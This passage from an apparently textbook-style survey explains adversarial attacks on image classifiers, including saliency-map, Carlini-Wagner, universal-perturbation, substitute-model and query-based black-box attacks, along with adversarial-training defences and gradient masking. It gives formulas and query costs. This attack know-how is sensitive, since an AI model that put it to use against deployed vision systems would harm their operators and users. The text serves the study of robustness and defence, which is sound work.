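Some attackers care more about how many features they change than by how much. For them, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, designed the Jacobian-based saliency map attack. The Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. For a target label $t$, the attack considers each pair of pixels $(p, q)$ and computes

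$$A = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad B = \sum_{i \in \{p,q\}} \sum_{j \ne t} \frac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i},$$

where $Z_j$ is the network's raw score for label $j$, before it turns the scores into probabilities. Among the pairs with $A > 0$ and $B < 0$, which raise the target's score and lower the total for the others, the attack picks the one with the largest $-AB$. It turns both pixels fully on, recomputes the derivatives, and continues until the network gives the target label or the attack reaches its limit on changed pixels.

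The attack uses pairs of pixels because few pixels pass both tests alone. Suppose one pixel has derivatives of 5 for the target and 0.1 for the other labels combined, and another has −0.5 and −6. Each pixel fails one test, but their sums, $A = 4.5$ and $B = -5.9$, pass both.

On MNIST, Papernot and colleagues got the classifier to output the chosen label 97.1% of the time, changing an average of 32 of the 784 pixels in the successful cases. Changing that many pixels takes about 16 steps of two pixels each, and every step needs derivatives for all ten class scores, but the attack still took less than a second per image.

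The changes are visible as bright specks. In a test, online participants correctly identified about 90% of digits with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed, compared with 95.3% of unaltered digits.

The method does not scale to large images. Inception v3 takes 268,203 input numbers, so the attack would have to search about 36 billion pairs at every step. Carlini and Wagner could not run it on ImageNet, and when they dropped the search over pairs, the attack's success rate fell sharply.

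### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the problem L-BFGS had tried to solve, finding the smallest change that produces a chosen label, and improved almost every part of the method. Their L2 attack minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big), \qquad x' = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1).$$

The second term is a margin loss. If the target's raw score is 2 and the highest other score is 5, the margin is 3, and the attack reduces it. With $\kappa = 0$, the term is zero once the target leads, so from then on the attack only shrinks the change. A larger $\kappa$ makes the attack continue until the target leads by $\kappa$, which also helps the example transfer to other models.

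Cross-entropy, the loss that earlier attacks used, works badly here. Its gradient is tiny while the network gives the correct label a high probability, so $c$ has to be huge to move the image at all. Near the boundary, Carlini and Wagner measured a gradient about 500,000 times larger. With a $c$ big enough to start the search, the loss then far outweighs the distance term, and the attack produces a larger change than necessary. The margin avoids this because raw scores change almost linearly between an image and its adversarial example.

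The change of variables keeps every pixel of $x'$ between 0 and 1, because $\tanh w$ always lies between −1 and 1. The attacker can therefore optimise $w$ without constraints. If the attack instead clipped pixels inside the loss, a pixel past the limit would have zero gradient and could get stuck there.

The attacker still has to find $c$. In this formulation $c$ multiplies the loss, so the best value is roughly the smallest one for which the attack succeeds. In their tests of loss functions, Carlini and Wagner ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 passes for one image. Many of those steps were a precaution, because 1,000 steps nearly always came within 5% of the best result. At the full 10,000 steps per round, attacking every CIFAR-10 training image once would take as many passes as 200,000 epochs of ordinary training.

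The attack produced the target label for every image tested, on all three datasets. For the easiest target label on CIFAR-10, the average L2 change was 0.17, a fifth of DeepFool's 0.85, so DeepFool's changes had been much larger than necessary. The attack also broke defensive distillation, which earlier attacks had failed to do.

Carlini and Wagner adapted the attack to two other norms. To change as few pixels as possible, they run the L2 attack, freeze the pixel that contributes least, and repeat until the attack fails. This changed 16 pixels on average for a random target on MNIST, compared with 56 for the saliency map attack on the same network. For L-infinity, they penalise every change above a threshold and keep lowering the threshold, because penalising only the largest change makes the search swing back and forth between pixels. The advantage was much smaller in this norm. On CIFAR-10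 with a random target, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.013, compared with 0.014 for the simple iterative attack, which took about a tenth of the time.

The stronger attack also corrected a conclusion drawn from a weaker one. Papernot and colleagues had started from a blank image and turned on pixels until the network classified it as a chosen digit. When the target was 0, 2, 3 or 5, the pixels formed a recognisable version of that digit, which suggested that the network had learned the digits' shapes. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with smaller changes, and none of the ten digits was recognisable.

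### One perturbation for many images

All of these attacks start afresh for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single change $v$ that fools a network on most images:

$$\|v\| \le \xi \quad \text{and} \quad P\big(f(x+v) \ne f(x)\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $\xi$ is the budget and $1-\delta$ is the share of images the attacker wants to fool. The algorithm builds $v$ up from DeepFool steps:

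1. Start with $v = 0$ and a set of sample images.
2. Add $v$ to the next image. If the label changes, move on.
3. If it does not, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that alters the label, and add it to $v$.
4. Project $v$ back into the budget.
5. Go through the set repeatedly until $v$ fools the network on the desired share of it.

Patterns computed from 10,000 ImageNet training images, with an L-infinity budget of 10 brightness levels, changed the labels of 93.3% of unseen validation images for CaffeNet, 84.0% for ResNet-152 and 78.9% for GoogLeNet. These rates count any change of label, including the occasional correction of a mistake. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one per label, still fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation images.

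The attacker computes the pattern once, and attacking each new image then requires only an addition. If building the pattern takes 1.5 million passes, that averages 30 passes per image over the 50,000 validation images, and 0.0015 over a billion images.

The patterns also fooled networks they were not made for. One computed for VGG-19 fooled five other networks on 53.6% to 73.5% of images. The networks gave most altered images one of a few labels, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect take up large regions of image space. Training the VGG-F network for five more epochs with a pool of ten patterns only lowered the share of images on which a newly computed pattern fooled it from 93.7% to 76.2%.

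### Training a substitute

An attacker without a model's weights can train a substitute model, as Biggio's group had done with PDF files in 2013. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues showed how to do this with very few real examples and only the labels that the target model outputs.

The attacker collects a small set of inputs, such as ten images of each digit, asks the target to label them, and trains a substitute $F$ on the answers. The next step creates new inputs where the substitute's output changes fastest:

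$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_{O(x)}(x)\big),$$

where $O(x)$ is the label the target gave and $\lambda$ is the step size. The attacker has the target label these inputs too, retrains, and repeats. Each round doubles the set, so the queries go where they tell the attacker most about the target's boundaries. Random noise did not work as a source of queries.

Papernot and colleagues tested this on a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained for them without revealing its design. They drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and expanded them into a set of 6,400 labelled images. The substitute trained on this set was only 67% accurate, yet FGSM examples made against it fooled MetaMind's model 78.72% of the time. The rate rose to 84.24% when they started from 150 MNIST test images instead. The perturbation size was 0.3, which is easy to see on a digit.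 They also attacked models hosted by Amazon and Google, using 800 queries for each, and the models misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of the examples respectively.

As with a universal perturbation, most of the work comes first. Once the substitute is trained, the attacker can make any number of examples without further queries. But success depends on transfer, and a good substitute is harder to train for a large network. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) objected in *ZOO* that the method had worked only on small networks and would hardly scale to ImageNet.

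### Estimating gradients from scores

Chen and colleagues proposed estimating the target's own gradient instead. This requires the target to return its confidence in each label. The attacker nudges one pixel value up and down by a small amount $h$ and compares the results:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h},$$

where $e_i$ changes only pixel value $i$. The function $f$ is Carlini and Wagner's objective, with the logarithms of the probabilities in place of the hidden raw scores. Probabilities themselves would work poorly because one label often has nearly all of the probability.

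At two queries per pixel value, a single gradient of Inception v3 takes 536,406 queries, or about three hours at 20 milliseconds each, while a white-box attacker needs one pass. Chen and colleagues therefore never compute a full gradient. They update 128 randomly chosen values at a time, which takes 256 queries. They also begin with a 32-by-32 pattern that they enlarge to fit the image, which cuts the number of values from 268,203 to 3,072. They move to finer patterns only when progress stalls, and they concentrate later updates on the regions where the pattern has already changed most. They report success rates comparable to those of the white-box attack.

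An attacker can save more queries by probing many pixels at once. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, by Andrew Ilyas and three co-authors (2018), adds random noise $u_j$ to the whole image and averages the results:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[f(x+\sigma u_j) - f(x-\sigma u_j)\big]\,u_j.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise and $m$ is the number of noise patterns. With 50 patterns, an estimate takes 100 queries, whatever the size of the image. The estimate is rough, but an iterative attack only needs steps that increase its objective on average. Targeted attacks on Inception v3 took a median of about 11,500 queries.

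### Attacks that see only the label

If the target returns only a label, small changes to an image usually leave the output unchanged. The boundary attack of Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber and Matthias Bethge (2017) therefore starts from an image that the target already labels wrongly, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original. Each step combines a random sideways move with a small move closer, and the attacker keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. The image moves along the boundary between wrong and correct labels and gradually looks more like the original. Lowd and Meek's spammer had similarly started from a message that passed the filter and moved it towards the spam.

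The attack minimises L2 distance and can match white-box attacks fairly closely if it runs long enough, but on an ImageNet network it used about 1.2 million queries per image. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), by Jianbo Chen, Michael Jordan and Martin Wainwright, needs far fewer. It finds a point on the boundary by binary search, then queries the model for the labels of many random points around it. Near the boundary, whether the label is correct depends on the direction of the change, so averaging the directions that give a wrong label and subtracting those that give the correct one shows roughly which way the boundary faces.

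### Square Attack

Square Attack, which Maksym Andriushchenko, Francesco Croce and colleagues published in 2020, uses the target's scores to guide a random search instead of estimating a gradient. In the L-infinity version, the attacker starts by adding vertical stripes of $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ to the image. Each step picks a square at a random position and sets the change inside it to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$, with one random sign per colour channel. The attacker keeps the new square only if it reduces the correct label's lead over the others. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

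Each attempt takes one query, and every pixel always uses the full budget. Squares work well against convolutional networks because the networks' filters respond to small patches of neighbouring pixels. On Inception v3, with a budget of 0.05, the attack averaged about 200 queries and failed on fewer than 1% of images.

The 6,000-fold difference between Square Attack and the boundary attack comes partly from their different goals and access to the model. Square Attack uses the model's scores and stops at the first example within the budget that gets any wrong label, while the boundary attack uses only labels and keeps reducing the distance. The estimate of 11,500 queries is a closer comparison because it is for the same network, budget and access to scores, but it is for targeted attacks, which are much harder.

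None of these searches is guaranteed to find an adversarial example, even where one exists. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) seeks black-box attacks that provably find one.

### Do stronger attacks transfer better?

In 2016, extra steps did not seem to help attacks on ImageNet networks transfer to other networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, also by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, found that one-step examples fooled other networks more often than multi-step ones did, and recommended one-step attacks for black-box use. The photographs had shown a similar pattern. Extra steps fit the change more closely to one network, and some of that fit doesn't help against another.

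Later methods reversed the result by making the steps less specific to the network under attack. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2018), by Yinpeng Dong and colleagues, keeps a running total of past gradients and follows its sign:

$$g_{k+1} = \mu g_k + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x_k, y)\|_1}, \qquad x_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{k+1})\big).$$

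The constant $\mu$ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep. Directions that persist from step to step build up, while those that keep changing cancel out. Accumulating gradients this way roughly doubled the transfer rate of the basic iterative method between ordinary ImageNet networks and raised it above that of FGSM, with no extra passes. The basic method's weaker transfer had come less from the number of steps than from how the attacker used them.

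The success of a transfer attack also depends on the surrogate. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) points out that benchmarks of transfer attacks use only undefended surrogates. It models attack and defense as a game and compares an attacker limited to undefended surrogates with one who can also choose a defended model. With that choice, the expected loss of accuracy was 3.73 times as large on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 times as large on ImageNet, increases of 12.58 and 4.22 percentage points. Earlier tests had therefore overstated how well defended models resist transfer attacks.

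| Attack | Access | Cost | What it minimises or maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | Weights | 20 passes at a budget of 16 levels | Maximises the loss within an L-infinity budget |
| DeepFool | Weights | Usually under three steps, with one gradient per label considered | Minimises the L2 change to any wrong label |
| Saliency map | Weights | About 16 steps on MNIST, with ten gradients each | Keeps the number of changed pixels low |
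| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | Weights | Up to 200,000 passes | Minimises the L2 change to a chosen label |
| Universal perturbation | Weights, while building it | DeepFool on up to 10,000 images per round, then no passes | Maximises the share of images fooled within a budget |
| Substitute model | Labels | 800 to 6,400 queries in total in the cases above, then none | Depends on the attack used on the substitute |
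| ZOO | Scores | 256 queries per update | Minimises Carlini and Wagner's objective |
| Random-direction estimates | Scores | Median of about 11,500 queries, targeted | Minimises the target label's loss within an L-infinity budget |
| Boundary attack | Labels | About 1.2 million queries | Minimises the L2 change |
| Square Attack | Scores | About 200 queries on average, untargeted | Minimises the correct label's lead within a budget |

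## Training on one-step attacks, from MNIST to ImageNet

An L-BFGS search could take up to 3,000 passes per image, so making one adversarial example for each of MNIST's 60,000 training images might take 180 million passes. FGSM needs 60,000, which is few enough for a training program to attack every image again in every epoch, so the examples are always computed from the network's current weights.

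### The first experiment, on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an even mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss under attack:

$$\tilde{L}(\theta, x, y) = \alpha L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)),\; y\big).$$

They set the weight $\alpha$ to 0.5, their first guess, and never tuned it. One backpropagation on the clean image gives both the weight gradient and the input gradient, so an update needs only two passes per image.

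Adversarial training lowered the error of their maxout network, which already used dropout, from 0.94% to 0.84% on ordinary test digits. They then widened each layer from 240 units to 1,600 and used the error on attacked validation images to decide when to stop training, because the error on ordinary validation images had levelled off. The wider network overfitted and had an error of 1.14% without adversarial training, but averaged 0.782% over five runs with it. This was the best published result for networks that don't use information about which pixels are neighbours, although it was statistically indistinguishable from an earlier method's 0.79%.

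The effect on attacked digits was far larger. The error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence on the digits it misclassified was still 81.4%.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained two control networks to test whether random noise, which needs no gradient, would work as well as adversarial training. One was trained on digits with every pixel moved up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, and the other on digits with each pixel moved by a random amount up to $\varepsilon$. The networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples, respectively, so the noise had given them almost no protection. The effects of random changes mostly cancel, and in many cases the noise lowers the loss. Penalizing the size of the first layer's weights failed too. At a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of the $\varepsilon$ used for adversarial training, the network got stuck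 with more than 5% error on its own training set, and smaller coefficients gave no benefit.

These tests used only one-step attacks. The adversarially trained network misclassified 19.6% of the examples made against the original network and 17.9% of those made against itself. This is odd, because an attacker with full access to a network should do better than one without. The gap was small, and it drew little attention until the same thing happened on ImageNet.

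### Scaling up to ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues took the method to ImageNet in 2016, using the Inception v3 network. Their attack was a one-step version of the least-likely-label method, with $y_{LL}$ for the least likely label:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big).$$

Each update went as follows:

1. Take a batch of 32 training images.
2. Attack 16 of them, using the network's current weights.
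3. Put the attacked versions in place of those 16 originals.
4. Update the weights on the mixed batch, counting each attacked image 0.3 times as much as a clean one.

With these settings, the attacked images carried 23% of the weight in the loss. Fifty machines each processed a batch at the same time, so one update used 1,600 images. Training ran for about 150,000 updates, or 187 epochs, with no attacks in the first 10,000 updates, and required roughly 112 million attacks in total. Ordinary training would have taken 240 million passes through the network. One-step attacks increased that by less than half, whereas 20-step attacks would have added more than two billion passes.

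A network trained at a single $\varepsilon$ became robust only at that $\varepsilon$. Kurakin and colleagues therefore drew a new $\varepsilon$ for every image, between 0 and 16 brightness levels, with small values more common than large ones.

| Attack | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step, least likely label | Ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
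| One step, least likely label | Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative, least likely label | Ordinary | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative, least likely label | Adversarial | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

Adversarial training protected the network well against the one-step attack, but not against iterative ones. In the second row, at a budget of eight levels, it raised accuracy under attack from 27.2% to 74.5%, only three points below accuracy on clean images. The iterative attack at that budget takes just ten steps, and it left the same kind of network with 3.0% accuracy. Against the basic iterative method, the adversarially trained network was slightly less accurate than the ordinary one, at 23.5% compared with 26.4%.

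The one-step rows hardly change as the budget rises from 2 to 16. A larger budget should let an attack do more damage, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists a failure to do so among the signs that an attack is not working properly. But the ordinary network's results also hardly change, so the one-step attack was a poor test on ImageNet even before anyone trained against it.

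Larger networks seemed to benefit more. Kurakin and colleagues varied the number of filters in each layer from half to twice the usual number, and with twice as many, accuracy under one-step attacks nearly matched clean accuracy. They recommended increasing capacity to improve robustness. The evidence from one-step attacks is ambiguous, because a larger network may also cause the attack to generate weaker examples. Under iterative attacks the trend was less regular, and no network's accuracy came close to its clean accuracy.

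### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested with ordinary FGSM instead, the network labelled 88.7% of attacked images correctly, compared with 76.6% of clean ones. The attack changed each pixel by up to eight levels.

They called this label leaking. FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label, and its single step turns that gradient into a simple, predictable pattern. A network trained on enough of these patterns can learn to recognise which label produced them. They counted a label as leaked if the network classified an example correctly when the attack used the true label but incorrectly when it did not. The adversarially trained MNIST network from 2014 also leaked labels, on 79 of 10,000 test digits at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Nobody had noticed because the attack still caused more errors than it removed.

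The effect disappeared with iterative attacks, and with attacks that did not use the true label. Kurakin and colleagues therefore advised against testing with FGSM in its original form, and compared several replacements for training. After 90,000 updates, networks trained on steps towards the least likely label or a random one had about 76% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of eight levels. Using the network's predicted label instead of the true one gave 40.9%, only slightly better than the 37.9% of a network with no adversarial training. Two kinds of random noise gave 35.0% and 34.4%, so noise did not help on ImageNet, just as it had not helped on MNIST.

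In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) directly tested whether a network can infer labels from perturbations. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM until robustness to multi-step attacks suddenly collapsed, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. They then gave every image a random label and ran FGSM as if that label were correct. FGSM is designed to push the network away from the label it is given, so the network should output the random label less than 10% of the time. After training at a budget of 16/255, it did so more than 90% of the time. At 8/255, the figure peaked at about 40%.

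In one of He and colleagues' collapsed networks, much of this behaviour depended on a single channel in the first layer. The network had 99.3% accuracy under FGSM and 0.1% under PGD. When they switched off that channel, accuracy under FGSM fell to 13.0%, while clean accuracy barely changed.

Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, saw label leaking even in networks that had never trained on perturbations made from true labels, so they offered a different explanation. One CIFAR-10 network, trained on steps towards the least likely label, scored 92.3% on clean images and 95.2% under FGSM at a budget of 16 levels. They found that a short way along the attack's path, the gradient pointed slightly against the gradient at the clean image. Moving further in the original direction then lowers the loss, so a full-sized step can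 overshoot and help the network classify the image correctly.

The two explanations may describe the same behaviour. He and colleagues also found that small steps fooled their network, and that only steps close to the full budget made it predict the label used in the attack. A loss that first rises and then falls along the attack's path would produce this pattern.

### Why training on iterative examples failed

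Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on adversarial examples made with iterative attacks. This took a lot of computation, gave no robustness and significantly reduced clean accuracy. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary.

Mixing clean and attacked images in the same batch may have been part of the trouble. Inception v3 uses batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using their mean and variance over the current batch, and clean and attacked images produce quite different means and variances. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, trained a 152-layer network on a 30-step attack with a budget of 16 levels, then tested it against a 2,000-step attack aimed at randomly chosen labels.

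| Training images | Accuracy under the 2,000-step attack |
|---|---|
| Clean and attacked, normalised together | 20.9% |
| Clean and attacked, normalised separately | 38.3% |
| Attacked only | 39.2% |

Kurakin and colleagues had recommended mixing clean and adversarial images in each batch, which now looks like bad advice for multi-step training. Mixing can't be the whole explanation, though, since Xie and Yuille still got 20.9% with mixed batches. They also used a deeper network, and their attacks usually started from a random point.

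The way images were normalised may also explain why adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST but reduced it on ImageNet. Kurakin and colleagues thought that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, which helps a network that overfits a small dataset but hurts on ImageNet, where networks still make many errors on their training images. But when Xie and Yuille normalised clean and adversarial images separately and used the clean images' statistics at test time, their network scored 0.4 points higher on clean images than the 78.9% from ordinary training. At least some of the loss on ImageNet therefore came from normalising the two kinds of image together. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019) used the same separation to raise clean accuracy.

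Kurakin and colleagues thought their network had indirect protection against black-box attackers, even though it failed against iterative attacks. Between two copies of Inception v3, 56% of successful FGSM examples transferred, but only 13% of those made with the iterative least-likely-label attack did. So the iterative attacks that beat the network were hard to transfer, and the network seemed to resist the one-step attacks that transferred well. The argument has a gap because the network had resisted one-step examples made against itself, while a black-box attacker makes them against some other network.

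### How a network learns to spoil the attack

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, tested that gap and found that the defence was weaker than it looked. Adversarial training is supposed to minimise the worst loss within the budget. One-step training minimises the loss at the single point that the one-step attack picks, $x_{\text{FGSM}}$, and a flexible enough network can make that loss small in two ways. It can become robust:

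$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\approx\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\approx\; 0.$$

Or it can reach what they call a degenerate minimum, where the attack picks a harmless point and the worst loss stays high:

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \;\ll\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Suppose an image has a single pixel and the budget is eight levels. The loss is 0.2 at the original value, 5 at +8 and 0.1 at −8. The attack should move to +8, but if the loss rises slightly towards the negative side for the first level or so, FGSM moves to −8 instead. Training then uses the loss of 0.1 and does little to reduce the loss of 5 at +8.

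Gradient descent does not directly optimize for such ripples. Goodfellow and colleagues had pointed out that the derivative of the sign function is zero or undefined everywhere, so the weight update cannot account for how the attack changes with the weights. But if a network develops a ripple some other way, its training loss is low, and further training does little to remove the ripple.

Tramèr and colleagues examined the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had adversarially trained. On an ordinary Inception v3, the one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that an iterative attack reached, averaged over 1,000 images. On the adversarially trained network, it reached 7%. The cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step perturbations, which would be 1 if they pointed the same way, fell from 0.13 on the ordinary network to 0.02 on the adversarially trained one. Even the ordinary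 network's low figures fit poorly with the idea that these networks are nearly linear.

This was gradient masking, but of a different kind from 2013, when gradients close to zero had protected the small sigmoid networks. Here the average gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17 after adversarial training, but it pointed in a direction that didn't help the attacker.

The next table gives the error rates that Tramèr and colleagues measured for Inception v3 and a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, at a budget of 16 levels. All the attacks target the least likely label.

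| Attack | Inception v3, ordinary | Inception v3, adversarial | Inception ResNet v2, ordinary | Inception ResNet v2, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% | 19.6% | 19.8% |
| One step, white-box | 69.6% | 26.6% | 50.7% | 21.4% |
| One step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% | 56.3% | 37.5% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% | 69.9% | 41.6% |

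For the ordinary networks, the white-box attack is much stronger than the transferred one, as expected. Adversarial training reversed this order. The adversarially trained Inception v3 got 22.0% wrong with no attack, 26.6% wrong when the attacker used its own gradient, and 36.3% wrong when the attacker used another network's. Athalye and colleagues later listed this reversal as another warning sign of masked gradients.

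One-step examples made on the adversarially trained Inception v3 caused 31.1% errors in Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for those made on the ordinary version. This suggests that training had weakened the perturbations themselves, because a network that had merely learned to resist them would still produce ones that fool other networks. *Gray-box Adversarial Training* (Vivek, Mopuri and Babu, 2018) found further evidence by saving CIFAR networks at each epoch of FGSM training and attacking the final network with FGSM examples made on the earlier versions. The final network resisted examples from the late versions but did badly on those from the early ones, which had not yet learned to produce weak perturbations.

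#### A random step first

If the misleading gradient exists only close to the original image, an attacker can move away before computing it. Tramèr and colleagues moved every pixel up or down at random by half the budget and spent the other half on a gradient step from there:

$$x' = x + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(u), \qquad x_{\text{adv}} = x' + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x', y)\big),$$

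where $u$ is random noise. In the one-pixel example, a random step to +4 leaves the ripple behind, and the gradient there leads to +8.

This attack still computes only one gradient, yet it raised the trained Inception v3's error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. It outperformed two gradient steps, so for that network a random first step was more useful than one that followed the gradient. It did not outperform two gradient steps on the trained Inception ResNet v2.

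Changing the label used in the attack does not prevent gradient masking. Kurakin and colleagues had trained with the least likely label, which avoids label leaking as they defined it, but the gradients were still masked. Adding the random step during training did not help much either. An MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues trained this way had more than 90% accuracy against the attack it trained on, but 18.0% against 20 steps of PGD.

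#### How much of the robustness was real?

One-step training gave some protection on small datasets. On MNIST, a 20-layer network that Na and colleagues trained on one-step attacks kept 60.2% accuracy under the basic iterative method at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, while an ordinarily trained one had 0%. A deeper network trained the same way on CIFAR-10 kept 59.4% when the attack could change each pixel by up to two levels, but only 9.2% at four.

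The degenerate minimum is not inevitable. Tramèr and colleagues found that randomly deleting input pixels during training largely prevented it in one of their MNIST networks but barely helped three others. One-step methods have improved a great deal since, and *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against a strong suite of attacks.

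### Ensemble adversarial training

A network can weaken the attacks it trains on only if those attacks depend on its own weights. In ensemble adversarial training, Tramèr and colleagues therefore generated some of the attacks from other networks, which they had trained beforehand and kept fixed. Half the images in each batch carried a one-step perturbation, computed from either the current network or one of the fixed ones, chosen at random.

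In principle, ensemble adversarial training needs less computation per batch than ordinary one-step training. The fixed networks never change, so their gradients can be computed once for the whole training set and stored. With three fixed networks, only one batch in four would then need a new attack. But Tramèr and colleagues did not store the gradients, and Inception v3 took 280 epochs to converge instead of 187. Vivek and colleagues object that someone also has to train the fixed networks first, which takes more computation with each network added. They proposed using earlier versions of the network being trained instead.

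Tramèr and colleagues tested the method on examples they made by running five attacks on three networks not used in training, and recorded the highest error rate that any combination of attack and network caused.

| Network | Clean images | One step, white-box | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step adversarial training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
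| Inception v3, with two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, with three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step adversarial training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, with two fixed networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Adding a third fixed network hardly improved the result. Most of the benefit seems to come from separating the attack from the network being trained, rather than from a greater variety of attacks. The gradients also became more informative. On the Inception v3 trained with two fixed networks, the one-step attack reached 13% of the iterative attack's loss. With three, it reached 18%, close to the 19% of an ordinary network.

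Tramèr and colleagues also proved a bound on the error from future transferred attacks, but it helps only if those attacks are not much stronger on average than the ones used in training. They had no such assurance for ImageNet and relied on experiments.

Their Inception ResNet v2 came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks and defences. It averaged 95.3% accuracy over all the submitted attacks, on images chosen to be easy. They released the network, and most of the final entries built on it. The average score hid large differences between attacks. The eventual winner also averaged 95.3% but dropped to 11.8% against some attacks. The entry with the best worst-case accuracy randomly altered each image before passing it to the released network, and never fell below 53.6%.

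#### The defence under stronger attacks

Tramèr and colleagues claimed that their defence was secure only against black-box attackers. They said that white-box attacks with several steps or a random first step still worked about as well as before. Athalye and colleagues therefore left the defence out of their 2018 tests of white-box defences.

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, measured the white-box accuracy of ImageNet networks. They ran eight kinds of attack, with up to ten steps and a budget of up to 16 levels, and counted the worst result. Accuracy was 1.3% after ensemble adversarial training, 1.5% for the network of Kurakin and colleagues, and 0.7% after ordinary training. Na and colleagues had found a modest gain on CIFAR-10. At a budget of four levels, accuracy under an iterative attack was 21.1%, compared with 9.2% for plain one-step training.

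The black-box claim held up better at first. Tramèr and colleagues had measured a worst-case accuracy of 66.6%, but none of the networks they used to make the transferred examples was defended. Kannan and colleagues made examples on a network trained against multi-step attacks, and these cut the accuracy to 47.1%. The network that produced these examples was itself vulnerable. Its training included an extra penalty for giving a clean image and its attacked version different scores, and Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% white-box accuracy for it, but *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reduced this to 0.6% with a stronger attack.

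Attackers can now fool defended networks with examples made on undefended ones. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability Against Defenses via Multi-Scale Transformation* (2025), examples made on ordinary versions of Inception v3 and Inception v4 fooled the three released ensemble-trained networks 82.5% to 90.0% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues had trained all three on one-step examples from Inception v3.

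## Training on multi-step attacks, 2017 onwards

Ensemble training kept the one-step attack and tried to prevent training from making it ineffective. In June 2017, Mądry and colleagues instead attacked every training image with many gradient steps, which required more computation. Kurakin and colleagues had tried a similar method on ImageNet the year before and gained no robustness. Mądry's version worked on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the most robust image classifiers in 2026 are still trained with methods derived from it.

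### The min-max objective

Training looks for the weights that solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is training. If training could bring this average close to zero, hardly any image would have an adversarial example within the budget, whatever attack someone tried. But the guarantee depends on the true maximum, and a real attack only finds a lower bound on it.

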